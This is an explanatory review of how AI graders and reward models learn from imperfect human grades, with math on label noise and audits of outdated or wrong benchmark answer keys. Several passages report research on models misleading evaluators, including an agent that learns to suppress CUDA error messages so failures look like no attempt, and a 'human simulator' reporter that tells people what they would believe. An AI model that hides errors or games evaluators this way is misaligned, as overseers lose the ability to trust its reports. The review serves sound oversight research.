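# Do graders trained on human grades learn accepted answers or correct ones?

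## Accepted answers, correct answers and how graders are trained

Developers of AI language models use automatic graders to score what their models write. They use the scores to measure how good a model is and to train it towards answers that score well. Some graders are short programs that compare an answer with a stored one. Others are language models that developers have trained on many thousands of human judgements. Both kinds depend on people's earlier decisions about which answers to count as right. Those people may have been mistaken, or the correct answer may have changed since.

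One question in SelfAware, a 2023 set of test questions, asks for the most populous country, and the stored answer is China. As Jiang, Chang and colleagues point out in *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), a model that answers India is marked wrong, although India is correct. Hertog, Gerland and Wilmoth, writing for the United Nations in 2023, expected India's population to match and then pass mainland China's in April of that year, at about 1.426 billion. SelfAware came out a month later, so its answer was probably already out of date. Much of its material comes from older question sets, some published between 2016 and 2018, when China still had more people, which would explain the outdated answer.

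### Three things that usually coincide

Most questions don't require us to distinguish the correct answer, the accepted answer and the grader's verdict, but this one does. The correct answer is the one that is right at the time of grading, which here is India. The accepted answer is the one that would be marked right by the human graders or under the answer key in use, which here is China. The verdict is the grader's output for a particular response, and it can also differ from the accepted answer. For example, a program that compares strings letter by letter gives "People's Republic of China" a zero against a stored "China", even though the people who wrote the key would have accepted it. Marking India wrong is a false rejection, and marking China right is a false acceptance.

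Researchers can study such cases only if they establish the correct answer independently of the key. Jiang and colleagues compared three answers to each question: the stored one, the model's, and a current one that an automated search found on the web. They counted how often the model matched the current answer but not the stored one. Their reviewers judged about 90 per cent of the retrieved answers to be accurate, so the current answers also contained some errors.

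Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, draw the same distinctions for training, separating an "oracle" reward for actual correctness, a human reward for what people approve under time pressure, and an automatic proxy that imitates the human reward. In their reading task, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The oracle was a panel of three to five people with no time limit. In experiments of this kind, "correct" often means a more careful human verdict, which might also be wrong.

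### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader checks whether a response exactly matches the reference answer in the key. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to tools the company is now withdrawing, describes a string check that returns 1 if the two match, including capitalization, and 0 otherwise. Looser settings give full marks if the response contains the reference answer, or give a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the wording overlaps. A string check is perfectly consistent, but it reproduces every mistake in the key and also rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

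Because wording varies so much, developers often prompt a language model, called a judge, to compare the answers. Under OpenAI's sample prompt, the judge sees a reference answer and a model's answer, and gives a 1 if they match exactly, 0.5 if they are somewhat similar in meaning and 0 otherwise. These scores measure only whether the two answers agree, so a judge that follows the prompt exactly gives "India" a 0, even if it would have answered "India" when asked the question directly.

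Open-ended tasks often have no reference answer to give the judge, which then has to rely on what it learned in training. An outdated answer key can't distort its grades, but its knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and it may miss the same things as the people who wrote that data.

A reward model is a grader that developers train on human judgements. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) describe the typical procedure in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, following guidelines that tend to ask for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as honesty. Developers then train a language model on these choices to output a single number for any prompt and response. That number stands in for the raters' judgement, so it reflects other qualities as well as truth.

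A less common kind of grader learns from labels on single responses. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls these graders "outcome reward models". Each training response is labeled 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the model learns to predict the probability of a 1. A response with faulty reasoning still gets a 1 if its final answer is correct. The labels come from a dataset or an automatic checker, so "correct" here means that the answer was marked correct in the dataset or passed the checker.

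### From choices to scores, and from scores to a new model

Pairwise choices do not come with numbers attached, so developers need a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden positive strength, *p*, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is A's share of their combined strength, *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B). If one writes each strength as e^*r*, where *r* is an ordinary score that may be negative, this becomes

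P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives 95 per cent. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

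Training then adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected). No term in this formula depends on whether the rater was right. Suppose a reward model scores a correct answer two points above a wrong one. If the rater chose the correct answer, the loss is about 0.13. If the rater chose the wrong one, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the model to narrow the gap or reverse it.

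Developers use the finished reward model to train another language model, the policy. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the goal as the policy's average score minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and so limits how much training for a high score changes the policy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a similar cycle but replaces the reward model with a check against a reference answer.

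Razin and colleagues also assume a "ground truth reward", an unknown function that expresses what the developers really want. They define a reward model's accuracy as the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as this function. Nobody can observe the function, so benchmarks measure accuracy against rankings by people or other AI systems, on the assumption that these reflect it. The word "accuracy" can mislead here, because a reward model that prefers China to India counts as accurate on that pair if the raters preferred China too.

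### Random error, systematic error and lag

A random error is a grading mistake that nobody could predict from the question or the response, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. The Bradley-Terry model allows for such errors by treating each choice as a noisy sign of the underlying strengths. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), likewise models a human grader as giving answers that can vary each time the same question is asked. Collecting enough samples averages out the noise. There is often a lot of noise. In a programming task that Wen and colleagues ran, the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts was only 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

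A systematic error recurs on a recognisable kind of question or response, so a model can learn it. Asking another rater the same question doesn't help, because they will probably make the same mistake. UK AISI says that getting round the error requires asking different questions.

In the programming task, for example, the evaluators had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple, with no large numbers or other awkward inputs. A program that works on small cases but fails on large ones has a fair chance of getting past such a grader. Wen and colleagues imitated these evaluators with a crude rule that approves any program that passes the two simplest tests in the dataset. The rule's verdicts correlated with the human ones at 0.59, almost as closely as the humans agreed among themselves. Actual correctness,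 which they measured with the full set of tests (34 per problem on average), correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49.

Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed prose answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when people check the work of models more capable than themselves. The problem may be worst where no clear standard exists. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that research on making AI safe involves many such "fuzzy" tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

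Lag occurs when a reference answer was correct when written but events or new knowledge have since made it out of date. For example, "China" was once the correct answer to which country has the most people. Like systematic error, lag affects a recognisable kind of question, in this case questions whose answers change over time. Lag can be fixed by updating the key from a current population table, without changing anyone's judgement, whereas a rater who favours confident prose will continue to favour it after the key is updated.

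### Two rules that fit the same grades

A grader trained on many human verdicts has not necessarily learned to recognise correct answers, even if nearly all the verdicts were right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. To forecast well, it must in some way represent what will happen in the room, even when a thief tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows a diamond. The developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on human answers, and only in situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened.

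Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's internal account of the room into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. Wherever the people were right, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only where a person would be fooled, and there the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

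The same ambiguity applies to an ordinary grader, which may have learned to give high scores to true answers or to answers its raters would accept. Correct grades on a thousand questions about capital cities fit both possibilities. The question about the most populous country could distinguish them, but only if the model has learned from other text that India is now ahead. If it hasn't, a preference for China is just ignorance. Christiano and colleagues similarly count a failure only if the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it "knows" that the answer is wrong.

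Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular account, likens whether training produces an honest reporter or a human simulator to a coin flip. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that training produces the honest reporter, because the predictor already models the scene and translating that model may be the most natural way to answer. But they also construct cases in which the human simulator is simpler. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Its imagined inhabitants see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain what they see with a handful of objects and rules of thumb for how those objects behave. An honest reporter has to store the exact cell pattern of every object, so its storage grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator needs only the inhabitants' rules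 of thumb, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a training process that favours simple solutions produces the simulator. This is a worst-case argument, and it doesn't show how often real training would do the same.

Collecting grades from someone who knows more than the raters would catch some graders that had learned accepted answers, but not all of them. In the vault, the person who tampered with the camera could label the case, and a reporter that imitates a casual viewer would then get it wrong. But a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a human could devise would still fit all the labels. Updating SelfAware's key has the same limitation, because a grader that prefers India afterwards may have learned what is true or only what better-informed graders accept.

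Everything so far assumes that the training grades contain no mistakes. If they do contain some, the human simulator has an outright advantage, because it copies each mistake while the direct translator is penalised for contradicting it. Christiano and colleagues still regard this as the lesser difficulty. They argue that if training already favoured the honest reporter, it could tolerate a small error rate. For a reporter that needs 10,000 examples, that rate would have to be significantly below one in 10,000. They note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, puts more weight on flawed data and expects it to cause trouble once AI is sufficiently powerful. Ordinary grading has a far higher error rate. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming task misjudged 31.3 per cent of the programs they saw, even before the model that wrote them had been trained to win their approval.

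## What theory predicts when the grades contain errors

A grader trained on grades that are wrong 31 per cent of the time may be much more accurate than the people who gave those grades, or it may fail on every question of a particular kind. The outcome depends mostly on how the wrong grades are distributed across the questions.

### What a grader learns from unlimited grades

Suppose people mark each response as acceptable or not, and the grader gives it a score *s* between 0 and 1. Developers usually train such a grader with the cross-entropy loss, which is −log *s* if the person accepted the response and −log(1 − *s*) if the person rejected it. If people accept a given response with probability *q*, the average loss is

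−*q* log *s* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*).

The slope of this expression is −*q*/*s* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*), which is zero only when *s* = *q*. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, the grader therefore converges on the probability that a human accepts the response.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove a similar result for reward models that learn from comparisons. Under some smoothness assumptions, and if training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss, the model's predicted preferences approach the annotators' preferences as the number of comparisons grows.

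Let *a* be the false rejection rate and *b* the false acceptance rate. A grader that can tell correct answers from wrong ones learns to score the correct ones 1 − *a* and the wrong ones *b*, so it ranks correct answers above wrong ones exactly when *a* + *b* is below 1. If people rejected 40 per cent of correct answers and accepted 40 per cent of wrong ones, the grader would still score every correct answer 0.6 and every wrong one 0.4. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) assumes the same condition, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) explains that it means the noisy labels still correlate positively with the true ones.

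A real grader is often unsure whether an answer is correct. If η is the probability that the answer is correct, given everything the grader can detect, its score becomes

*b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)η.

This rises with η as long as *a* + *b* is below 1, so the errors don't change how the grader ranks answers, but they can change which ones it passes. Natarajan and colleagues show that a grader which passes everything above 0.5 passes answers for which η exceeds (0.5 − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). If people wrongly reject 10 per cent of correct answers and wrongly accept 40 per cent of incorrect ones, the grader passes any answer with more than a 20 per cent chance of being correct. If those rates are 5 and 55 per cent, it passes every answer, even though it still scores correct answers at 0.95 and incorrect ones at 0.55.

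In that case, the solution is to put the pass mark halfway between the two scores, at 0.75. Natarajan and colleagues prove that an equivalent change, which weights the two kinds of training mistake differently, recovers the best possible classifier. They also give a corrected loss in which the label errors cancel out on average. Part of their bound on the remaining error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *a* − *b*), so the corrected loss needs far more data as the labels become close to random. On an artificial dataset, both methods exceeded 88 per cent accuracy with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted. Both need the error rates, but developers who don't know them can tune for them.

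This assumes that the error rates are the same for every question, which *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) calls a very special case of noise that varies with the input. A flexible grader learns a separate acceptance probability for each kind of question it can recognise, so *a* + *b* has to be below 1 for each kind, not just on average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) gives an example from programming, where the tests were too lenient but still separated good programs from bad ones on average. Training against them kept performance on separate problems within a margin the researchers had set in advance. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the lenient tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could identify beforehand.

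### Comparisons with flipped labels

For reward models, the equivalent of a random error is a comparison recorded the wrong way round. Suppose raters would prefer response A to response B with probability *P*, but a slip reverses each recorded choice with probability *e*. The record then favours A in two cases: the rater preferred A and no slip occurred, or the rater preferred B and a slip did occur. The reward model learns the sum of the two probabilities:

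(1 − *e*)*P* + *e*(1 − *P*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*P*.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this formula to study language models trained directly on comparisons. The next table applies the formula with a flip rate of 25 per cent. The margin is the difference between the two responses' Bradley-Terry scores, log(*P*/(1 − *P*)).

| True preference for A | Learned preference for A | True margin | Learned margin |
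|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.745 | 4.60 | 1.07 |

In the middle row, the preference falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and the margin shrinks by more than half, but A stays ahead. It would stay ahead at any flip rate below 50 per cent, because 1 − 2*e* is then positive. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the same result for labels on single items. But the flips destroy information about how much better A is. At this flip rate the learned preference cannot exceed 0.75, so the margin cannot exceed 1.10, even when A is obviously better.

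Sun and colleagues argue that this is often enough. If developers only want to pick the better response, the reward model's scores just have to put responses in the same order as the true scores, a property called order consistency. The flips do slow learning. For a training method that corrects for them, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to 1/(1 − 2*e*) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. A flip rate of 25 per cent doubles the bound, so it takes four times as many comparisons to reach the same bound as with no flips. A flip rate of 40 per cent takes 25 times as many.

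Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct a bias that raters share. In Sun and colleagues' account of the Bradley-Terry model, each rater judges a response by its true value *r* plus a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's biases towards two responses varies randomly around zero. If raters instead add an amount *c* on average to some responses, perhaps long or confident ones, the probability of preferring A to B becomes σ((*r*_A + *c*_A) − (*r*_B + *c*_B)), and the reward model learns *r* + *c*. Nobody can tell from the choices alone how much of that sum is value and how much is bias.

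### A category of outdated answers

Lag has the same effect, but only on one category of question. Suppose one question in ten has an accepted answer that is now out of date, like the one about the most populous country. On these questions, human graders accept the correct answer 10 per cent of the time and the old one 90 per cent. On all other questions, they accept correct answers 80 per cent of the time and wrong ones 20 per cent.

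| Questions | Share of the data | Correct answer accepted | Old or wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| All others | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Pooled | 100% | 73% | 27% |

If a grader can recognise the outdated category, for instance because its questions ask about populations or current office-holders, it learns the first two rows separately. On outdated questions it scores the correct answer 0.1 and the old one 0.9, and more data only reinforces these scores. Both error rates in this category are 0.9, so they add up to 1.8, above the limit of 1.

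A grader that can tell which answers are correct but cannot recognise outdated questions can only learn acceptance rates pooled across all questions. These are 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 for correct answers and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 for wrong ones. The grader therefore prefers correct answers everywhere, even on the outdated questions, where its training grades were nearly always wrong. If the acceptance rates within each category stayed the same, this would hold until outdated questions made up three-sevenths of the data, or about 43 per cent.

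Ordinary validation would pick the worse of these graders. If developers turn the scores into pass or fail and compare them with fresh human grades, the grader that recognises the category agrees with people 81 per cent of the time, and the other 73 per cent. It also has a lower average cross-entropy loss, at 0.48 against 0.58, so training will tend to produce it if the model can recognise the category.

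The hopeful result rests on a strong assumption. The grader needs an internal sign of correctness that works the same way on outdated questions as on others, but it must have no way to tell the outdated questions apart. Both conditions are hard to meet at once, because a model that knows India has overtaken China probably also knows that China used to be first, and can use that to recognise an outdated question. A model that knows less is no safer, because it may think China is still the correct answer. Greater capacity therefore helps a grader learn where people's grades are wrong as well as which answers are correct.

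With unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, a grader always learns the human acceptance rates. It learns the correct answers to the outdated questions only if something stops it from treating those questions as an exception, such as too few examples or a training process that favours simple rules. Proofs that a student model can outperform its teacher also depend on something preventing the student from copying the teacher's mistakes.

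### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even careful people can give systematically wrong grades when they see too little. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who compare two runs of an AI agent but see only part of each, such as a log. From the log, an evaluator forms a belief about what happened and estimates how good that outcome would be. The evaluator then tends to choose the run with the higher estimate, following the same logistic rule as before.

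If there are unlimited comparisons and each log is determined entirely by what happened in the run, standard training learns a reward equal to the run's apparent value, up to a constant. A policy that maximizes this reward produces the runs that look best to the evaluator.

In one example, the agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. It can add a short instruction to the install command to discard error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA. The evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried, and regards not trying as better than a visible error. Unless the evaluator is suspicious enough of logs that don't mention CUDA, the agent learns to hide its errors.

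Lang and colleagues prove that a similar effect must occur whenever the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not the one that performs best. A policy's apparent performance minus its actual performance equals the evaluator's average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Moving from the best-performing policy to the best-looking one raises apparent performance and lowers actual performance, so this difference must grow. Overestimation must therefore rise, underestimation must fall, or both. They call a rise in overestimation "deceptive inflation" and a fall in underestimation at the expense of real performance "overjustification".

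Overjustification can leave the evaluator worse off. Another of their agents installs NumPy, a library for the programming language Python, and by default a successful installation leaves no message. If the evaluator suspects that a missing message means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce long, detailed logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

Developers could try to correct for what the evaluator can't see, but Lang and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The evaluator's comparisons therefore reveal only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. Many pairs of values have the same average, and no amount of further data can separate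 them. In four small simulations, allowing for the evaluator's limited view led to the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, since theory predicted that the comparisons would leave the values ambiguous there.

A rater who hasn't heard that India overtook China is in a similar position, although the rater is missing a piece of general knowledge rather than part of a log.

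### Training a policy against an imperfect score

A grader that ranks answers correctly still has to teach. For RLVR with random errors, the condition is the same as before. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study a common algorithm that scores several responses to one prompt and compares each with the group's average. Correct responses earn 1 − *a* on average and wrong ones *b*, so what drives learning is the difference, *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*. If *p* is the share of wrong responses, it changes at the rate

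−η(*J*/*S*)*p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is now the learning rate and *S* is the spread (standard deviation) of the rewards. When *J* is positive, wrong responses die out, provided that the policy sometimes writes a correct one to begin with. When *J* is zero the policy drifts, and when it is negative the wrong responses take over. Errors that leave *J* positive change the speed of learning but not where it ends. Rad and colleagues found the predicted boundary when they added artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python.

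Their equation applies to each prompt separately, so it also covers lag. On the outdated questions above, *J* is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8, so training pushes the policy towards the old answer. If the key accepts only the old answer and the policy never writes it, every response scores zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, that developers usually train for a limited time, so slower learning lowers final accuracy. A penalty for moving away from the starting model has a more lasting effect, because the policy settles at a point that depends on *J*, and longer training may not close the gap. They also point out that no comparable theory exists for errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

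However, *a* and *b* don't stay fixed when the errors are systematic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that the rate of such errors depends on what the policy writes, which changes during training. In one of their arithmetic experiments, the checker accepted near misses, and within about 50 steps it was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all responses then earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from. They found that a checker with a very low initial false acceptance rate can still ruin a policy, so neither the initial error rates nor *J* can predict the result.

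Accuracy is an unreliable guide to reward models as well. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on tasks that included factuality, and found that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than highly accurate ones. One explanation, from Razin and colleagues, is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy learns from the differences between them. If a reward model gives almost the same score to every response that the policy is likely to write, the policy gets almost no training signal, even if the order is perfect. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores raised to the power −1/3. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one that scores one good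 response well above the others.

They tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, with another reward model standing in for the ground truth. After one pass through the data, the variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the real improvement. Accuracy on the model's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, though the reward models included a perfectly accurate one that they had deliberately given a low variance. Combining accuracy and variance gave the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because a policy trained for long enough against an inaccurate reward model may get worse.

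This makes flipped labels a little more harmful than they seemed. They preserve the order of two responses but shrink the margin between them, and large margins shrink the most. Because the shrinkage is uneven, rescaling the scores would not undo it.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on training. In the simplest version of its model, training changes a response's tendency to appear in proportion to both how likely the policy already is to write it and how far its score is above the policy's average. An error is therefore usually harmless if the policy hardly ever writes the response, or if the mistaken score is still below average and the response wasn't one of the best available.

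The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one. Shang and colleagues identify a less obvious one, where a bad response gets a middling score but the policy is much more likely to write it than the best response. The policy then moves towards the bad response and can get stuck there for a long time.

The same mechanism makes some errors helpful. Suppose the correct scores are 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre but common one, and −1 for all the others. A policy trained on these scores first settles on the mediocre response. If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the policy goes straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single prompt, a very simple policy and exact calculation of each training step.

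An error can be helpful in this way only if there is a mediocre response, and a question with one right answer and no partial credit doesn't have one. If the question asks for the most populous country, scoring China above India is harmful when the policy sometimes gives each answer, and mostly harmless when it almost never answers China.

Shang and colleagues used their classification to build a new measure of accuracy that ignores a misranking if the inferior response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models, and the new measure usually predicted the real improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They suggest this may be partly because rankings carry too little information about the true reward, and partly because the test sets lack many of the prompts and responses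 that matter in training.

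## Audits of answer keys: how often the accepted answer is wrong or out of date

To find out how many answers in an answer key are wrong, and which ones, someone has to work out the answers again from the questions. Several groups did this for well-known test sets in 2025 and 2026. They found both answers that had been wrong from the start and answers that had once been right but were now out of date.

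### Answers that events have overtaken

To measure how out of date answer keys were, Jiang and colleagues took five sets of factual questions and had a language model pick out those with checkable answers that change over time. They compared the answer keys for these questions with the answers current in July 2025 and with answers from eight language models, most of them small, released between July 2023 and September 2024.

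Let *k* be the answer in the key, *c* the current answer and *m* the model's answer. Their three measures are then:

- Dataset Drift Score = share of questions where *k* ≠ *c*
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = share of questions where *m* = *c* but *m* ≠ *k*
- Temporal Alignment Gap = (share where *m* = *c*) − (share where *m* = *k*)

The drift score describes only the answer key. The misleading rate counts correct answers that are rejected because the key is out of date. The alignment gap equals the misleading rate minus the share of questions on which the model gave an outdated answer and was marked correct, since questions on which the key is still right cancel out. A positive gap therefore means that the model lost more marks than it gained from outdated answers in the key.

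| Question set | Released | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

These percentages are shares of the time-sensitive questions only. A set that also includes questions whose answers don't change, such as who wrote a certain novel, has a smaller share of outdated answers overall. The alignment gap was positive in 70 per cent of cases, so the models' answers usually matched the current answers more often than they matched the key.

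The figures are less precise than their decimals suggest, because roughly one in ten retrieved answers were wrong, and these errors count as drift wherever the key was still right. BoolQ's score is especially hard to believe because its questions are yes-or-no, and a random key would disagree with the current answers only about half the time.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had the highest misleading rate, losing marks for current answers on 24.1 per cent of the time-sensitive items in Natural Questions. The drift score there was 24.2 per cent, so the model gave the retrieved answer on almost every question where the key had apparently drifted. No other model did so on more than about two-thirds of them. But Jiang and colleagues had also used GPT-4o-mini to extract the answers from web pages, so some of this agreement may come from the model making the same mistake twice.

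An old source text can make lag worse. BoolQ includes a passage with each question, and when Jiang and colleagues gave the passages to one model, Qwen2.5-7B, its alignment gap fell from +2.7 to −12.2 points. The passages were often as old as the answer key, and the model took outdated answers from them that matched the key.

### Keys that were wrong from the start

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the same name, with 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for the language models of the time. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About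 accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports in rounded figures that published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the answers and supported about 50 per cent, while the other 20 per cent depended on interpretation.

One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The accepted answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and doesn't appear in published tables of the Earth's noble gases.

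Phan and colleagues later ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated expert disagreement at about 18 per cent. The rate rose to 25 per cent when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between 18 and 29 per cent may therefore come from how many experts have to object. None of these figures is an exact count of wrong answers.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, several models attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts then decided whether to accept it as written. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Where a question looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts settled on a final version. This added 1,143 usable questions. The in-house experts could not resolve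 the remaining 689.

Not all 1,143 answers were wrong, because some repairs changed only the worked solution, which graders normally ignore. When the answer itself was at fault, the problem was usually a plain mistake rather than formatting or vagueness. In biology and medicine, plain mistakes made up 97 per cent of the answer faults. For example, one key gave the reticular formation, a network running through the brainstem, as the source of a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

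Correcting the text-only questions that had faulty wording or answers raised models' scores on them by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2 rose from 14 to 52 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 20 to 50. Across all text-only questions, the gains were about 8 to 12 points. The models' stated confidence also matched their accuracy much better on the corrected questions, which suggests that many of the confident answers originally marked wrong had been right.

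Some of the gain could come from how the answer key was corrected. Zhai and colleagues had language models propose corrected answers after seeing earlier models' attempts at the same question. Experts made the final choice, but the proposals may have biased the new key towards answers that models tend to give.

### Why tests built to defeat models collect bad keys

A failure rate this high among expert-written questions probably results from how the exam was built. Phan and colleagues sent a question to human reviewers only if leading language models had failed it. Models may fail a question because it is hard or because its answer key is wrong, and this filter lets both kinds through. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 reached human review. The reviewers didn't have to check a worked solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

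Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong, and that a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. It then disagrees with the key on all 50 of those questions. If it answers 60 per cent of the other 950 correctly, it also disagrees with the key on the 380 it gets wrong. The key is wrong in 50 of the 430 disagreements, or about 12 per cent.

Now take a model that answers 99 per cent of the sound questions correctly. It disagrees with the key on only 9.5 of them on average, so the key is at fault in 50 disagreements out of 59.5, or 84 per cent. If *f* is the share of bad keys and *p* is the model's accuracy on sound ones, then

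P(key at fault, given a disagreement) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)).

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Chance that the key is at fault, with 5% bad keys |
|---|---|
| 60% | 12% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

If 5 per cent of the answers in a key are wrong, a disagreement between the model and the key is more often due to an error in the key than to one by the model once the model's error rate falls below about 5.3 per cent. The usual assumption that the model is wrong when it contradicts the key therefore works well for weak models but poorly for strong ones.

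A filter that keeps only the questions a model fails will keep these disagreements, so the right-hand column also gives the share of bad keys in the resulting test. A stronger model filters out more of the sound questions and none of the bad ones. For Humanity's Last Exam, if 5 per cent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that remained, or 27 per cent. This is only an illustration, since some attempts were probably rewrites of the same question, and human reviewers then chose the final 2,500. But it shows how contributors who were right 95 per cent of the time could have produced an error rate like the one FutureHouse found.

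*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of mathematical questions whose organisers took more precautions. Contributors could submit a question only if at most three of five models solved it. They had to write out a full solution, which in several cases exposed a mistake in their own answer. They could then inspect one another's questions, and a language model reviewed every question for errors. Finally, contributors rechecked those of their questions that no model had solved. By the calculation above, most of the remaining wrong answer keys would be among these.

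### Physicists re-mark the physics tests

By 2026 the best models were strong enough for the last rows of the table to apply. Physicists were using them for serious work, yet the same models scored poorly on several physics tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked faculty members and graduate researchers, most of them at Yale, to find out why. Each reviewer took questions from a familiar subfield and put each case into one of three categories:

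- a model error, where the question and key are sound and the model's answer is wrong;
- a grader error, where the question and key are sound and the model's answer is right, but the grader rejects it;
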